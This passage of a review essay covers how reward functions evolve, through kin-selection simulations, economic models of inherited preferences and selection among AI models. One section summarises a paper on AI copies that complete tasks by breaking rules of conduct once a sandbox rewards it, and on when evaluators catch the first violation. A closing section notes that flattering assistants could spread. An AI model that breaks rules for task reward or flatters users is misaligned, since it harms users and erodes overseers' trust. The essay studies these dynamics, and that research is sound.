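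Rosseau and colleagues tested this reward on two networks. The first had 64 agents, one for each combination of six two-valued genes. Every agent played against every other and could learn a separate response to each opponent. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above the threshold predicted by Hamilton's rule. Without the added term, they all learned to defect. This is a good check that the learning works, but not independent support for Hamilton's rule, since the reward already contains the rule.

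In the second test, agents could not tell their opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. They lived in eight communities of eight genetically identical agents. Cooperation was more common when agents had fewer links to other communities and when the benefit was large relative to the cost. The reward formula explains this pattern. If links between communities are a tenth as likely as links within them, an agent shares an average of about 75% of its genes with its opponents, so cooperation is worthwhile once the benefit exceeds about 1.3 times the cost. If all links are equally likely, the average falls to 49%, and the benefit has to be about twice the cost.

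Rosseau and colleagues have so far only proposed a world with births, deaths and mutation. They plan to use Neural MMO, a video-game environment in which agents gather food and water and can fight. They suggest rewarding agents for keeping their genes in existence, for increasing the number of copies, or for both. The third reward is the same as the one in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*. They expect more complicated relationships than those between fixed teams. For example, an agent might be closely related to two others that are barely related to each other, and so have a reason to make peace between them. They argue that the earlier grid worlds did not clearly demonstrate such behaviour, but they did not test it in their own networks either.

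Even in that proposed world, mutation would change an agent's genes and therefore which agents it counts as relatives, but the rule that rewards it for relatives' success would stay fixed. A test of whether the rule itself can evolve would need to make the weight on others' success heritable and free to mutate, including to zero. Agents would also need a way to recognise relatives without reading their genes. Nearness might be enough if the young stay close to where they were born, as they did in Kanagawa and Doya's foraging world. An inherited reward for neighbours' success would then benefit relatives more often than strangers, though agents that had lost it could still exploit neighbours that kept it.

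## What economic theory proves about inherited preferences

Since the early 1990s, economists have studied whether accurate preferences survive competition from inaccurate ones. In the contest over food, for example, an individual with accurate preferences feels an injury to be as bad as it actually is.

Economics usually takes preferences as given and works out what people will choose. In 1992 Güth and Yaari introduced what Güth later named the indirect evolutionary approach. As *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) summarises it, preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines fitness, and fitness determines which preferences spread. A preference here acts as an inherited reward function, and the number it assigns to an outcome is called utility.

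These models mostly leave out the inner loop and assume that agents already choose the best action for their preferences, given what they believe. This assumption makes proofs possible, but it limits the results to agents that learn well. Robson (2001), a review of the biological basis of economic behaviour, also separates rationality from preferences, defining rationality as how well an individual maximises its utility with the information it has, whatever that utility is.

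### Rewards that correct a mistaken belief

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want food and sex instead of simply wanting descendants. In their model an agent makes one decision, to accept or refuse an option such as a risky meal. It succeeds, meaning that it lives to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it refuses. The agent receives a signal about each probability and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one signal is much less reliable than the other. Success is worth 1 to the agent, failure is worth 0, and accepting brings an extra reward y. It therefore accepts if:

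(estimate of p) − (estimate of q) + y > 0

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y makes the agent undecided exactly where p and q are equal on average. If the agent already judges such borderline cases correctly, y should be zero, so that only success is rewarded. Otherwise, evolution can improve the agent's choices by making it like or dislike eating for its own sake.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent perceives it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent sees a random number between 0 and 1 and treats it as q. With no extra reward for eating, the agent accepts whenever p exceeds the random number, and it succeeds 50% of the time. In borderline cases p averages 1/2, which is more than 1/3, so the agent should accept. The best extra reward for eating is 1/3, which raises the success rate to 52.5%. An agent that knew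 q would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the reward recovers a little under half of the success lost to the useless signal.

Evolution could improve the agent's beliefs instead, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this is much harder. A mutation can easily strengthen sexual desire but can hardly build in the knowledge that a random encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth. They also cite Robson's argument that an agent with utility only for descendants would have too few births to learn from effectively.

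The best reward for an activity thus depends on the agent's error in borderline cases, not on how valuable the activity is. Courtship needs no reward of its own if an animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. But if an agent's information is almost worthless, the reward may have to be strong enough to override it. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest the urge to blink as an example. This may also partly explain why the size of the box rewards was such a poor guide to how much opening boxes contributed to fitness.

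A useful reward can depend on what the agent turns down. Suppose an animal judges the dangers of hunting well but underestimates the risk of famine. A strong liking for meat would send it on hunts it rightly considers too dangerous, while a weak one would let it walk past meat it ought to eat. Discomfort at leaving visible meat uneaten avoids the problem, because it encourages the animal to eat what is there without making a hunt more attractive. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why cashews are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry.

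### Pleasure on a limited scale

Another group of models assumes that utility has an upper and a lower limit and that agents cannot notice small differences in it. Suppose an animal feels pleasure on a scale from 0 to 10 and cannot notice differences smaller than 1. If berry patches hold up to 100 berries and pleasure rises evenly with their number, the animal cannot tell a patch of 42 from a patch of 48. If most of its choices are between patches of 40 to 50 berries, it would do better with a scale that runs from 0 at 40 berries to 10 at 50. It could then notice a difference of one berry, though all patches below 40 would feel the same.

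Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, finds that the best utility function is steepest where an agent has to choose often and where mistakes do the most damage to fitness. The function should also shift when conditions change. If a good season brings patches of 50 to 60 berries, a patch of 50 that used to feel excellent should now feel like the worst available. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, derive a reference point that shifts with what the individual can currently achieve. Habits and comparison with other people are special cases of it, and happiness keeps returning to its long-term average. This fits the searches by Dubey and colleagues, in which rewards based partly on comparison helped agents learn.

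The results on limited information and limited sensitivity don't require a population. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent's chance of success does not depend on anyone else's preferences, so evolution selects the optimal reward, which a single-agent search could in principle find. Maximising expected fitness one agent at a time is the right criterion here, even though the reward it selects is not fitness.

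### When every copy has the same luck

This criterion can fail when relatives share their risks. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study a lineage of copies that choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant asked to share a document can send it or withhold it. In each generation the environment favours one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. A copy that takes the favoured action leaves m copies, and one that takes the other leaves none.

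Suppose that the environment favours the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%. If a share f of the copies does the task, the lineage grows by a factor of mf in a task generation and m(1 − f) in a conduct generation. After T generations, of which k favoured the task, its size has changed by a factor of:

mᵀ × fᵏ × (1 − f)ᵀ⁻ᵏ

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Over a long run k/T approaches 0.8, so the average log growth per generation approaches:

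g(f) = log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

The slope of this function is 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f). It is zero when 0.8(1 − f) = 0.2f, which gives f = 0.8. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies do the task, which is also the share of generations that favour doing it. In gambling, this is the Kelly rule for dividing a stake between outcomes.

An individual copy in this lineage succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). It would succeed 80% of the time if it always did the task, but a lineage in which every copy does so dies out in the first conduct generation. With m = 2, the possibilities compare as follows:

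| Share of copies doing the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Expected growth per generation | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 | × 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.36 | × 1.21 |
| 95% | 77% | × 1.54 | × 1.05 |
| 100% | 80% | × 1.60 | Extinction |

The third column shows that an average can mislead. After 20 generations, a lineage that always does the task has an expected size of about 12,000 times its starting size, the highest of any lineage. But it has a 98.8% chance of having died out and only a 1.2% chance of having grown a million-fold. A lineage that divides its copies 80 to 20 will typically have grown about 47-fold.

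A search that scored copies one at a time would therefore choose the wrong behaviour. It would rate always doing the task highest, at 80%. Its scores would not reflect the danger of all the copies failing together, because chance would affect each trial separately. The experimenter could correct this by scoring whole lineages on their log growth. The copies never interact, so this shared failure is the only thing the single-agent search leaves out.

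The mix also has to arise within each lineage. In the contest over food, a population could be half animals that always fight and half animals that always yield. But here, a population in which 80% always do the task and 20% always follow the rules would lose all its rule-followers in the first task generation and everyone else in the next conduct generation. If the behaviour comes from an inherited reward, either that reward must lead identical copies to act differently, or the offspring must not all inherit the same reward.

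Exact matching depends on the assumptions. If each copy had its own luck, always doing the task would be best for the lineage as well. If all copies have the same luck in half of all generations, the best share of task-doers is 88%. If they always have the same luck, but task-doers in a conduct generation still leave a tenth as many copies as rule-followers do, the best share is 89%. If task-doers leave a fifth as many or more, it is 100%. The case for some hedging is therefore stronger than the case for any particular ratio, but there is no reason to hedge when failure is mild enough.

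Shared risk can also affect how much an agent should value the future. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, show that when all risks are individual, evolution favours discounting later rewards at a rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate. When survival rates vary for everyone at once, evolution favours a higher rate.

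### Fixed weights and learned trade-offs

Brennan and colleagues extend the model to many situations, each with its own frequency of rewards for the task. The copies inherit a policy for choosing between the two actions, not a reward function. The paper compares three kinds of policy in a simulated environment with 144 situations, which differ in how much is at stake for the task and for the rule. In 60 of them, humans never reward doing the task.

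The task-only policy always does the task. It grows fastest in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only task completion. Among humans, its lineage lasts an average of 1.6 generations.

The fixed linear policy is the closest to an agent with inherited reward weights. It multiplies each of the two stakes by a fixed weight, and the larger the difference between the results, the more likely it is to do the task:

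probability of doing the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.18 × task stakes − 2.98 × conduct stakes))

These are the best weights for this environment. They never lead to extinction, but under them a valuable enough task can outweigh any rule. When the conduct stakes are 2.5, humans never reward the task, yet this policy does the task more than half the time once the task stakes exceed 3.4. Any positive weight on the task stakes has this effect when those stakes are high enough.

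Under the learned policy, if a lineage has met a situation n times and the environment favoured the task k of those times, the lineage does the task there with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n). Copies inherit both counts, so they benefit from what earlier generations learned, unlike the newborns in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations. As experience accumulates, the policy approaches the human frequencies in every situation.

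Brennan and colleagues measure how much log growth each policy loses per generation compared with the best possible one. The fixed linear policy loses 0.074, which would leave its lineage at less than 0.1% of the best possible size after 100 generations. The learned policy loses more at first, but it overtakes the fixed one after about 1,260 generations and loses only 0.005 after 20,000. Brennan and colleagues compare learning with only one narrow kind of fixed policy and do not claim that it is better than fixed policies in general.

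### How long learned conduct lasts

The paper calls it socialization when the rewards that shape the learned policy come from humans. Suppose a lineage has met a situation 100 times and humans rewarded conduct every time. It then enters a sandbox that always rewards the task. After n encounters there, its probability of breaking the rule is:

(1 + n) / (102 + n)

This reaches one half at n = 100, so reversing the lineage's habit takes as much experience as forming it did. The first violation comes much sooner. If an evaluator checks one copy at each encounter, the chance of catching a violation starts at about 1% and rises by nearly one percentage point each time. By the 12th encounter, the evaluator is more likely than not to have seen one. With 1,000 earlier encounters, reversal takes ten times as long, but the first violation is likely within 37 encounters.

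A policy that discounts older results is easier to corrupt. If it moves a tenth of the way towards the latest result each time, a sandbox reverses it within seven encounters, however long its socialization lasted. A built-in prohibition cannot be reversed, but a lineage with a wrong one dies out. If humans reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, a lineage that never takes it dies out after 20 encounters on average.

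In the experiment most relevant to reward learning, Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the simulated environment. Networks that learned from the rewards for their own actions almost always chose whichever action humans rewarded more often, which is best for one copy but fatal for a lineage. Other networks learned to predict which action would be rewarded. When they kept rehearsing their whole history, they came close to the human frequencies, and after about 21 sandbox encounters per situation they broke rules only 12% of the time. Without rehearsal, they broke rules more than 97% of the time after three or four encounters. Ordinary reward learning evidently does not produce the hedge by itself.

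The model has other limits, most of them stated in the paper. Its agents cannot manipulate whoever judges them or ask for clarification before acting. The learned policy copies whatever its environment rewards, wise or not. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether language models behave the same way, but have not yet run it.

### A taste for selling

The other result that needs a population concerns rivals that respond to one another. Two sellers bring quantities q and q′ of the same product to a market, where the price is 1 − q − q′. A seller's fitness is its income:

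q(1 − q − q′)

Each seller may also inherit an extra reward t for every unit it sells, so it maximises q(1 − q − q′) + tq. The slope of this reward with respect to q is 1 − 2q − q′ + t. Setting it to zero gives the seller's best quantity:

q = (1 + t − q′)/2

The rival, with its own extra reward t′, likewise chooses q′ = (1 + t′ − q)/2. Solving the two equations together gives:

q = (1 + 2t − t′)/3 and price = (1 − t − t′)/3

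The seller's fitness is the product of the two:

(1 + 2t − t′)(1 − t − t′)/9

If neither seller has an extra reward, each sells 1/3 and has a fitness of 1/9, or 0.111. If one seller inherits t = 1/4, it sells 1/2 and the rival cuts back to 1/4. The first seller's fitness rises to 0.125, while the rival's falls to 0.063. The extra reward makes the seller misjudge its own interests, but it also commits the seller to a large quantity, and the rival's best response is to sell less.

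Selection then favours an extra reward in the rival too. For any given t′, fitness is highest at t = (1 − t′)/4. Both sellers have the best value given the other's only when t = t′ = 1/5. Each then sells 0.4 at a price of 0.2, for a fitness of 0.08, which is lower than when neither had the extra reward, even though selection favoured the fitter seller at every step.

The result is different if the rival cannot respond to t. Its quantity q′ is then fixed as far as the seller is concerned, and the seller's fitness is:

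((1 − q′)/2)² − t²/4

Any extra reward, positive or negative, now lowers fitness, so t = 0 is best whatever the rival sells.

A single-agent search would return t = 0 if it tested sellers against a fixed quantity, and t = 1/4 if it tested them against a responsive rival with no extra reward. The value t = 1/5 appears only when the rival's reward also evolves. Each value maximises one seller's expected fitness against the corresponding opponent, but none maximises the two sellers' combined fitness.

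Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) generalize this result in *What to maximize if you must*. They prove that in almost every game where actions can vary continuously, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of the bias helps its owner when rivals respond to it. This is because a small bias causes almost no direct loss. For a seller with t = 0.01, the direct loss is t²/4, or 0.000025, while the rival's response brings a gain of about 0.001. Selection therefore does not lead the population back to preferences that match fitness exactly.

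Their paper also covers a more general market in which each unit a rival sells lowers the price by b. The extra reward that evolves is b²/(4 + 2b − b²). They state this formula for b between −1 and 1, and at b = 1 it gives the 1/5 derived above. If b is −0.5, each seller's output raises the price the other receives, as with products that people buy together. The extra reward is then about 0.09, and each seller's fitness rises from 0.444 to 0.463. Inherited biases can therefore make everyone better off or worse off, depending on how the agents affect one another.

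### Whether rivals can tell

The advantage of commitment depends on rivals responding to the individual's own reward. Consider a population in which every seller has t = 1/5, and a mutant appears with no extra reward:

| | Mutant's fitness | Other sellers' fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals respond to the mutant's t | 0.071 | 0.08 |
| Rivals cannot tell and keep selling 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

If rivals can tell that the mutant is less eager to sell, they sell more, and the mutant loses. If they can't, the mutant spreads.

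*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies which outcomes are stable when players observe each other's preferences always, never or some of the time. If players cannot observe preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, meaning that no player could raise their own fitness by acting differently. A stable outcome must be efficient if they can observe them, so no other outcome would give every player higher fitness.

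The sellers seem to contradict this, since selection lowers their fitness even when rivals respond. This is probably because they can inherit only one kind of bias. A wider range of preferences would include one that led a seller to sell 0.4 against an ordinary rival but only 0.25 against a rival with the same preference. Sellers with this preference would do as well as the others against ordinary rivals and would earn 0.125 against each other, so they would spread. Which preferences evolve therefore depends on which ones mutation can produce and who can observe them.

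The results are more delicate when players only partially observe each other's preferences. Dekel and colleagues found that even a small chance of seeing an opponent's preferences perfectly can make some otherwise stable outcomes unstable. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that this does not happen if the signal is almost uninformative, however often players receive it. Heifetz and colleagues found that the sellers' bias survives when rivals observe it with limited error.

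When preferences are visible, they can also be faked. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) points out that a mimic can signal a preference without having it, and so get the benefit without the disadvantage. In the market, a seller that only appeared to have t = 1/4 would make a rival with no extra reward cut its quantity to 1/4. The mimic could then sell 0.375, its true best quantity, and earn 0.141 instead of 0.125. In the paper's model, the abilities to deceive and to detect deception evolve together with preferences. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* also lets agents choose whom to deal with, and finds that neither selfish preferences nor preferences for efficient outcomes always win.

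In the contest over food, the success of the accurate reward also depends on whether animals can recognise each other's preferences. An animal that feels the true harm of an injury will yield to an opponent it knows will fight. A rare animal that feels no pain from injuries therefore gains 2 units of fitness in every contest if the others can recognise it, compared with about 0.5 for everyone else. If they can't, it has no advantage, because it also averages 0.5.

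Commitment can work even when rivals can't observe each other's rewards. Heifetz and colleagues note that players with very limited knowledge can reach the same outcome by adjusting to each other over several rounds. This is most likely where a few agents meet repeatedly. In a population like Kanagawa and Doya's, with hundreds of short-lived prey, an agent probably learns to respond to its neighbours in general, so one mutant's unusual reward would hardly change how the others treat it.

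## Telling an adapted reward from an accidental one

An inherited reward affects births and deaths only through the behaviour an agent learns from it. Agents whose reward functions lead to the same behaviour will therefore leave equally many descendants on average, even if the weights in those functions differ. This means an evolved weight can be large, small or have an unexpected sign for reasons unrelated to selection.

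### Different weights, same behaviour

The foragers in Kanagawa and Doya's 2024 simulation inherit one weight for food and one for effort. Suppose a meal lies 50 steps away at full power. Each step at full power adds about 1.13 times the effort weight to the agent's reward, so the whole trip, ignoring discounting, is worth:

food weight + 56.5 × effort weight

| Food weight | Effort weight | Reward for the trip | Worth going? |
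|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.05 | 1.18 | Yes |
| 8 | −0.1 | 2.35 | Yes |
| 0.4 | −0.005 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 4 | −0.1 | −1.65 | No |

The top three pairs have the same ratio, so the same policy is best under each of them. If one plots the two weights as a point on a plane, all the points on a straight line running outwards from zero are equivalent. Mutation can carry a lineage a long way along such a line without any effect on what its members ideally do, and a food weight that rises from 4 to 8 need not mean that food has come to matter more. (Potential-based shaping gives further rewards with the same best policy.)

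*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) avoids the problem by fixing one weight, the penalty for pain, so the others can change only relative to it.

Real agents may not reach the best policy, and then the size of the weights can matter. Some learners choose each action with probability proportional to e^value. If one of two actions is worth 0.1 more than the other, such a learner picks it 52% of the time. Multiplying all its rewards by ten raises that to 73%, so it explores less.

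Kanagawa and Doya train their agents with PPO but set the fixed bonus for random behaviour that it often includes to zero, so larger rewards can't make that bonus count for less. The size of the rewards could still affect learning, because each newborn has to learn to predict its own returns, and larger returns are further from its untrained predictions. An average life in the standard arena allows only about six rounds of learning. One could check for an effect by doubling both reward weights in some newborns and counting their children.

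The size of a weight also affects the next generation. Mutation size doesn't depend on the parent's weights, so a parent with a food weight of 0.1 has a 6% chance of producing a child that dislikes food, compared with about 0.1% for a parent with a food weight of 5. Large food weights might therefore spread because they protect descendants from harmful mutations, even if they do nothing for the parent.

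### Four other ways to get an evolved weight

A weight may have become common because selection favored its effects, but it may also have spread through drift or as a by-product of a useful weight inherited with it. Mutation bias can also make a weight common, if the mutation rule tends to push weights in some direction or away from where they started. Chance history can have the same result when several rewards would work and an early accident decides which one a population ends up with.

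Kanagawa and Doya tried to exclude some of these by comparing their evolved weights with a random walk. They applied the mutation rule 100 or 1,000 times in a row, with no births, deaths or learning. The random-walk weights stayed near zero at first, then spread into the four corners of the permitted range. In the simulation, by contrast, nearly all food weights were positive, so Kanagawa and Doya concluded that evolution had happened.

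The comparison deals well with mutation bias, because the mutation rule adds positive and negative changes equally often and so cannot explain why food weights ended up positive. The rule could explain why they are large. After 350 mutations, about as many as in a standard run, roughly a third of unselected lineages would have a food weight above 4 and another third would have one below −4, ignoring the limit of 10. The sign of a food weight is therefore much better evidence of selection than its size.

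The random walk is less informative about drift, because its lineages are independent, while the agents in a simulated population are related. In a standard model of drift, everyone in a population of 140 descends from a single ancestor who lived about 280 generations earlier, on average. The last 5,000 agents of a run can therefore have similar weights without any selection, so they are closer to one observation than to 5,000. All five standard runs ended with mostly positive food weights, which would happen about one time in 32 without selection. The five runs with moving food ended the same way, and the chance of all ten doing so without selection is about one in 1,024. This is good evidence that selection produced the liking for food, though it comes from ten observations rather than tens of thousands.

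The effort weights are harder to interpret. Two runs ended with positive weights and three with negative ones, a split consistent with chance. But the three negative weights stayed small, whereas only about 9% of unselected weights would be within 1 of zero after 350 mutations. Selection may therefore have held the effort weight near zero in those runs.

Historical chance could then explain the other two. Agents with effort weights of 4 and 5 both drive their motors hard almost regardless of food. Small mutations would barely change their behaviour, so selection would have little to act on, and only a rare large mutation could bring the lineage back to a mild dislike of effort. On this account, a population that happened to acquire a strong liking for effort early on would probably keep it, even if a dislike would serve it better.

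The weights changed least in the small arena, where food was easy to get. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection, but that can't be the whole explanation, because weak selection would let the weights drift. A simpler reason is that the small arena had fewer generations. Agents there lived about 120,000 steps on average, which allows roughly 85 generations in a run of ten million steps. After 85 mutations, half of all unselected lineages would still have a weight within 1.7 of zero, and after 350 mutations, half would be within 7. Selection may well have been weak in the small arena too, but testing that would require comparing the arenas after equal numbers of generations.

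The liking for poison could be a by-product of selection for liking food. The first lineage to acquire a strong liking for food would have spread whatever weight its reward function happened to give poison. Later mutations could change that weight, but it would fall reliably only if selection against it was strong enough.

### Tests that would settle a case

A neutral control shows what happens to a weight that has no effect. The simplest version gives every agent an extra weight that mutates and is inherited like the others, but that the reward formula ignores. This weight passes through the same family tree as the food weight, with the same number of generations and the same families that happened to do well. In another version, all agents learn from one fixed reward, so the inherited weights have no effect. If food weights became positive in the ordinary runs but not in the fixed-reward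 runs, neither drift nor mutation could be the reason. Kanagawa and Doya's random walk is a partial substitute, since it includes the mutations but not the family tree.

Swapping rewards between lineages tests whether a reward causes the success associated with it. Relatives live near one another, so a family near good food will seem to have successful weights whatever those weights are. Kanagawa and Doya counted the children of agents with different weights in some of their prey-predator experiments, but this does not remove the problem. Giving newborns another lineage's weights would remove it. The swap would be unusually clean in these simulations because newborns inherit no skills. For the two prey lineages, it would show whether their rewards were enough to make one gather in groups and the other escape alone.

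A direct competition is the obvious test for the two kinds of effort weight. One could start an arena with 25 agents from a run that evolved a liking for effort and 25 from a run that evolved a dislike of it, turn off mutation, and see whose descendants take over. If the two rewards were equally good, each group should win about half the time, and the agents that like effort would win nine or more of ten contests by chance only about 1% of the time. The published experiments include neither this contest nor a swap. The two prey lineages did share a world, but they arose there on their own, and nobody set their starting numbers.

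Repeated runs, the only test that researchers have routinely done, can show which genes are unlikely to have changed by drift alone. In Bailey's simulation, agents inherit genes for their bodies. Over ten runs under constant conditions, some of these genes drifted up in some runs and down in others. Others changed in the same direction in all ten, which a drifting gene would do only once in 512 times. In a typical run, the average maximum body mass rose from 25 to 36 kilograms and the energy reserve that agents maintained roughly doubled.

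Agreement between runs does not rule out mutation bias, which would push every run the same way. The limits on the body mass gene's range are one likely source of bias. An earlier version of the paper, *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024), gives those limits as 0.01 and 50 kilograms. The gene started in the middle of that range, so the limits don't explain the rise in body mass.

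### Rewards that mothers rewrite

These tests assume that a child receives its parent's reward with only random changes. Bailey's method, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), drops that assumption. The agents, called Ents, live for up to 200 simulated seconds in a world of edible plants, and reproduce when two of them touch while at least one is ready to be a mother. Their reward includes weights for eating, reproducing and collecting coins. It changes as follows:

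1. An Ent inherits its mother's reward weights, along with a table of how much reward of each kind to expect by each age.
2. During its life, the program adds up the reward it gets from each source.
3. When it becomes a mother, the program compares each total with the expected amount for its age. If the total is higher, the weight and the expectation both go up by a fixed step. If the total is lower, both go down.
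4. The child copies the new values, and the mother keeps them too.

Only the direction of the difference between actual and expected earnings affects the inherited weight. With the step size in the 2024 version, a mother with a coin weight of 0.3 who has earned less from coins than expected passes on a weight of about 0.289. It would take about 26 such births in a row to bring the weight to zero.

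Coins are useless, and time spent collecting them is time not spent eating or mating. Populations with a fixed policy always died out if 50 or more coins fell every ten seconds. Bailey started with 10 and increased the supply steadily, reaching 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds:

| What could change | Populations surviving a slower increase | Populations surviving a faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
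| Body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Policy, rewards and body genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning alone delayed extinction but did not prevent it, because the Ents were still learning from a reward that favoured coins. With RULE, the average coin weight in the surviving populations fell from 0.3 to 0.03 or 0.04, and the Ents left many coins on the ground. When body genes could also change, populations died out if coins increased quickly. Bailey suggests that harmful combinations of genes shrank the population before its rewards could adjust.

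Whether the coin weight rose or fell depended on what the coins did. When they became "vitamins", which added energy and made reproduction more likely, the weight rose to its maximum of 1 in all 12 runs. When they became a weak poison, it fell to about 0.01, and 9 of 12 populations survived. All 12 populations given a strong poison died out. Bailey attributes those extinctions to the faster increase in supply, but the poison was also stronger in those runs, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. In a further test, the coin weight started at almost zero in Ents that had never met a coin. It stayed there when the coins were useless and rose to 1 when they were vitamins. This is a good control because the updating rule and the starting weight were the same in both cases.

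### Is a rewritten reward still inherited?

RULE is a form of Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit changes that their parents acquired during life. Biologists have mostly rejected this as an explanation of animal evolution, but Downing, in *Development and the Baldwin Effect*, points out that it is useful in evolutionary computation. RULE still meets the inheritance condition for natural selection, since a child's coin weight is an exact copy of its mother's at the moment of copying and within about 0.01 of her weight just before. Many animal traits are less similar between parent and offspring.

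The rule still depends on selection, because it reinforces whatever mothers happened to do, good or bad. A mother who has collected unusually many coins passes on a higher coin weight even if the coins are killing the population. Selection corrects this because updates occur only at births, and Ents that waste less time on coins give birth more often. Bailey describes the result as effectively a majority vote.

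RULE does not clearly meet the condition that differences in the trait must cause differences in reproduction. All Ents share a single policy, trained on everyone's experience, and an Ent does not observe its own reward weights. Two Ents in the same situation therefore behave alike even if one has a coin weight of 0 and the other 0.6. A low coin weight keeps its owner away from coins no better than it keeps other Ents away. In a population of 100, it contributes perhaps 1% of what trains the shared policy, and all Ents benefit equally from that contribution.

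The coin weight apparently fell because it reflected how successful mothers had behaved, not because a low weight made them successful. The low weight was useful to the population, which died without it. But by the definition used here it isn't an adaptation of the individual Ent, because it didn't give any Ent more offspring than her neighbours. It is more like a custom that a community revises according to how its members fare. If each Ent had her own policy, or if the shared policy could depend on each Ent's weights, the same updating rule could produce rewards that selection favours in the ordinary way.

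Reward functions might be inherited and selected within a single animal's lifetime. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) discusses the hypothesis that patterns of brain activity copy themselves, with variations, from one group of neurons to another, and that the more successful patterns spread. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that such patterns could encode reward functions. The parents and offspring would then be patterns, and a reward could be an adaptation to conditions inside one brain without being passed to the animal's young. Hamidi and Deacon accept that these mechanisms are hypothetical.

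### What evolution leaves unexplained

Hamidi and Deacon nevertheless argue that evolution cannot by itself explain agency, meaning what makes something an agent with goals, even though it seems to explain where an organism's rewards come from. They argue that evolution has no goals to pass on. More importantly, selection needs things that already maintain and copy themselves, and the theory of evolution does not explain how such things arise. Genes do not explain it either, because DNA does nothing without a system that reads it, and that system also needs explaining.

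Hamidi and Deacon look for the answer in thermodynamics. A living thing has to keep taking in energy and material to avoid falling apart, and this work of maintaining itself gives it something at stake. They think any account of agency has to start there, although they do not think this would be enough to explain agency in humans.

The argument applies especially to simulated foragers. Their energy is a number in a program, and their bodies would last indefinitely if the program did not delete them. Programmers also supplied the learning algorithm, the counterpart of the system that reads DNA, which turns a reward weight into behaviour. Selection in such a world may explain why the food weight is positive, but it does not explain why the agent exists.

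The best reply is that these are separate questions. Biologists can explain why a moth has dark wings by showing that birds ate the pale ones, without a theory of how life began. Similarly, an explanation of why a lineage likes food can take for granted that its members learn and reproduce. These starting assumptions can also be quite modest. Once something simple can copy itself with variations, selection can help to build the metabolism, senses and learning that make later organisms much more clearly agents.

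This reply supports the claim that a reward can be an adaptation, but making it means accepting much of what Hamidi and Deacon say about agency. A positive food weight could pass every test described above even in a system that has no stake in whether it eats.

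## AI agents that are copied and selected

AI developers copy models, alter the copies and withdraw those that do badly. Selection could therefore act on deployed systems without anyone setting up an evolutionary experiment. As before, it could act on the systems' goals only if those goals vary, are inherited by copies and affect which systems get copied.

### Models as parents and offspring

Developers create plenty of variation among models by fine-tuning them (training them further on new data) and merging them (combining their weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does). Anyone can do the same with models whose weights are public.

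A fine-tuned copy starts with its parent's weights, so it inherits skills and habits that Kanagawa and Doya's newborn prey had to learn for themselves. It can also inherit traits that nobody selected. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) describes merging several image generators using only Japanese prompts. The merged model got better at Japanese prompts and still handled English ones well.

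The developer keeps the training reward separate from the model's weights, and a deployed model normally runs without it. The developer may reuse the reward, perhaps with changes, to train the next model. Selection could therefore act on the tendencies in a model's weights or on the rewards that developers carry over between training runs. Only these carried-over rewards are inherited reward functions in the sense used so far. Such a reward would be an adaptation if developers kept it because earlier models trained with it had done well.

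Unequal copying is harder to define. A popular model runs on more computers, but it has no descendants if the company replaces it with one trained from scratch. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) define an individual as enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. A lineage, such as a model family, consists of individuals that share an inherited policy, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. Under this definition, a new version can continue the old lineage if it behaves the same way.

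### Changes made on purpose

The comparison with a breeding population is weakest where developers choose the changes. A breeder who wants calmer dogs has to wait for a calm puppy to be born. A developer who finds that a model flatters its users can look for the cause, change the reward and train a replacement. If this works, the new model is honest because the developer understood the problem, as with any hand-written reward. Developers can also bring back an old version or copy an idea from a rival's unrelated model.

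Selection explains more when developers train several variants and keep the best scorer without knowing why it scored best. Selection can also favour traits that nobody would have asked for. For example, flattery could spread if people keep using whichever assistant they enjoy most.

### Breeding or going feral

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and set the selection criteria, from ecosystem scenarios, in which AI systems reproduce in an open environment where the selection criteria emerge.

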